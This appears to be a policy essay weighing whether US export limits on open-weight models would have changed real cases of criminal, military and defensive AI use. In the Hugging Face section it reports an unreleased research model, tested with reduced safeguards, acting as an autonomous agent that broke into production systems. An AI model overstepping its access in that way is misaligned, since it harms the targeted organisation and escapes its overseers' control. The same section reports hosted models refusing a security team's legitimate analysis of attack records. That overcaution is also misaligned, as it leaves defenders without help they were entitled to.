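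Criminals' own conversations are evidence that doesn't depend on a provider's records. Transmit Security, a company that sells fraud protection, cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Some of those mentions will have referred to chatbots in general, because many people call any chatbot "ChatGPT". Still, together with Check Point's finding, this is reasonable evidence that hosted services were most criminals' default in early 2026. It is much weaker evidence about the months after GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, and almost no evidence about intelligence agencies, which don't discuss their tools on forums.

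### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese armed forces

On November 1, 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes the year before. Representative McCaul said the news showed why Congress needed his ENFORCE Act, to "keep American AI out of China's hands". Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argued that the researchers' use of Llama was not much of a threat, because the model dated from early 2023 and China had several of its own that were as good as American ones or better.

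Later PLA documents support the reply, because they mostly name Chinese models. In a report in the Taipei Times (2025), Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a March 2025 notice in which a military unit in Anhui Province sought a cyber training range that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and be capable of "intelligent attack".

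Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, reports that Beihang University, a major PLA research partner, has filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve how drone swarms make decisions. He also cites procurement data showing that 70% of the organisations that won AI-related military contracts in 2023 and 2024 did not describe themselves as state-owned. The PLA is evidently willing to buy from ordinary technology companies, and Remler argues that none of them could legally refuse to help if the Chinese Communist Party asked.

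These documents show what the PLA wants and what its researchers have tried, but a tender or patent doesn't prove that a unit has a working system. Remler thinks some units have begun to use the models for intelligence work, but that the models are not yet ready for wider military use. Large models need too much power to run on weapons. The models also make errors when there is jamming or sensor damage, and are hard to integrate with older military software.

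Withholding weights also doesn't stop a foreign army from learning from a closed model. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged that the PLA had very likely adapted models from OpenAI, which kept its best models closed at the time, as well as from Meta and Chinese developers. *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, another Reuters story, published in The Citizen, describes one method. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, couldn't use a commercial model directly on classified material, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries and ran it inside military networks. Reuters identified about two dozen more cases with links to the military.

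According to Remler, Claude, a closed model, reportedly helped US forces with targeting in Iran in 2026, when they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is the most striking military use of a language model on public record. An army that has a good relationship with a developer doesn't need published weights, and the PLA can presumably get the same cooperation from Chinese companies.

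### GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its production systems. OpenAI later identified one of its unreleased research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards, as mainly responsible. Commey reconstructs what happened next from both companies' accounts.

After a break-in, Hugging Face's security team had records of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and wanted AI to help reconstruct them. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but they refused because the records contained real attack commands and exploit code, which the safeguards treated as a hacking attempt. The team then finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also meant it didn't have to send the records, including stolen credentials, to another company.

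The case shows that a closed model's safeguards can obstruct legitimate defence during an incident, but not how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't name the services that refused, nobody has compared open and closed models on the same incident, and Commey doesn't know how long it would have taken to get an exemption from a provider. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in people finding open models useful, but it still recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards and that security teams have a tested model of their own ready for work those services reject.

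Commey suggests another solution that doesn't require anyone to publish weights. Providers could offer an emergency mode to incident responders they have already identified, with a separate workspace for each case and a review afterwards. A developer could also give a critical organisation a private copy of a model. Either would probably have worked for Hugging Face, a well-known company with its own security staff. A small hospital is less likely to have made such arrangements before an attack.

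Other defenders have tested GLM-5.2 outside an emergency. Axios reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend to customers who want something close to the best closed models.

### American defence buyers

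CSIS's 2024 paper gave four reasons why the US Defense Department might benefit from open models. One is competition among suppliers. Training a large model is so expensive that a few big companies tend to dominate the industry, and open models give smaller contractors something to build on.

CSIS emphasizes maintenance more. A military AI system needs retraining as conditions change, and only the developer can retrain a closed model. The paper compares weights to the technical data that mechanics need to service a helicopter. The US Army turned down a bid for a new aircraft, even though it was $3.6 billion lower than the winner's, because the company's plans for sharing such data were incomplete. With open weights, the department can ask any qualified contractor to maintain the system.

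The other two reasons are security and specialised work. The department can run an open model on its own classified network without having to certify the developer, and outside researchers can look for faults in the model. The department can also retrain it for tasks that big commercial developers ignore.

These are sensible reasons, but CSIS called its evidence preliminary and asked the department to start recording where it uses open models. No public record of this seems to exist yet. Some of the paper's examples are of open-source software such as Linux, which runs on Army phones and Navy ships. These examples show that the armed forces are comfortable with open code, but not that they rely on open models.

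Policy has moved in the direction CSIS wanted. Woodward and Rogoyski describe NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in the national security agencies, as an instruction to adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers. Commey reads it more narrowly, as permission to do so when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit a mission. They agree that it requires agencies to keep control of the systems they depend on. Commey adds that agencies must ensure no vendor can unilaterally switch off or substantially change a system. Holding the weights is the surest way to meet that requirement, although a contract for a private copy of a closed model could also meet it.

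### Allied governments and their fallback

Governments without a leading AI company face the same problem with less bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August 2026 that access to American models is now part of national cyber defence and that Washington can revoke it within days. They cited the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos that June.

They advise these governments to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback in a domestic data centre. They also recommend regularly testing the switch between them. A government should store the weights itself, because a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. With these measures in place, a government would still have a model after another sudden withdrawal, though a worse one.

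By one estimate, the necessary computing would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and adapting an open model to a national language would cost under $10 million. Most countries with national AI programmes already adapt open models in this way, since training a leading model from scratch would cost billions. Britain is expanding its public computing, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. But Isambard-AI draws only about 5 megawatts of power, while a single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times that.

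An older model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. But Woodward and Rogoyski call it "a floor, not parity", since attackers may have something better. They also admit that an open model's origins may be a concern, and that the best ones come from China, which could stop publishing them. Their evidence is mostly about plans and budgets, so it doesn't show how well an open model would perform as a fallback if a government had to switch to it during an attack.

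Their comparison with satellite navigation is helpful. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europeans spent heavily on their own system, Galileo, even though the United States never used that power against them. A restriction on open weights might have a similar effect, because allies would see it as a second American decision that could leave them without AI. But few of them could afford to build the equivalent of Galileo, so they would be more likely to download a Chinese model.

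### What an export restriction would have changed

The table lists the main cases and what might have happened in each if the United States had already required a licence to publish capable open-weight models and refused to grant one.

| Case | Model, and how people reached it | Likely effect of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 organisations, 2025 | Claude, through a hosted service | None |
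| Russian-linked espionage and ShinyHunters, 2025–26 | Claude, through a hosted service | None |
| The hacker in Zhuhai, 2026 | DeepSeek, through a hosted service | None |
| PLA-linked researchers, 2023 | Llama, from published weights | Perhaps a delay, or a different model |
| PLA tenders and patents, 2025 onwards | Mostly DeepSeek and Qwen | None |
| Hugging Face's investigation, 2026 | GLM-5.2, on its own machines | None |
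| US defence agencies | Various, with few public records | Fewer suppliers, but private copies still possible |
| Allied governments' fallback | Open weights from several countries | Greater dependence on Chinese models |

Llama is the only case in which the restriction might have kept a model from a user whom American officials worry about. A rule like the Diffusion Rule would not have covered the first Llama, which Meta trained with far less computing than that rule's threshold, so the restriction would have had to apply to quite small models. The researchers could also have used another country's open model, or trained a Chinese model on the output of an American one, as Unit 96941 did. By late 2024 they had good domestic models, so the restriction might have delayed their experiments by a year or so.

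A joint restriction by Washington and Beijing would have changed more. Criminals on Russian-language forums could not have downloaded GLM-5.2, for example. But the PLA and China's state-affiliated hackers could still have got models directly from Chinese companies. The hacker in Zhuhai could have kept using DeepSeek's hosted service unless the company or the government cut off access.

An import restriction would have affected Hugging Face much more than an export rule. If American companies had not been allowed to run Chinese models, the team would have had to find an American open model that could do the job or persuade a provider to lift its safeguards during the investigation. An American model might well have been good enough, but nobody seems to have tested one on the same records.

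These cases don't rule out a future one in which an American export rule would help. If an American laboratory published a model that was clearly better at hacking than the Chinese models, attackers would have a reason to choose it, and they might run it on a private machine for the first serious attack, where no one could identify it. Supporters of a restriction can fairly object to waiting for a documented case, since investigators would struggle to document one. They would still need to explain how a rule about weights would have stopped the attackers in the existing cases, who managed with Claude accounts and DeepSeek subscriptions.
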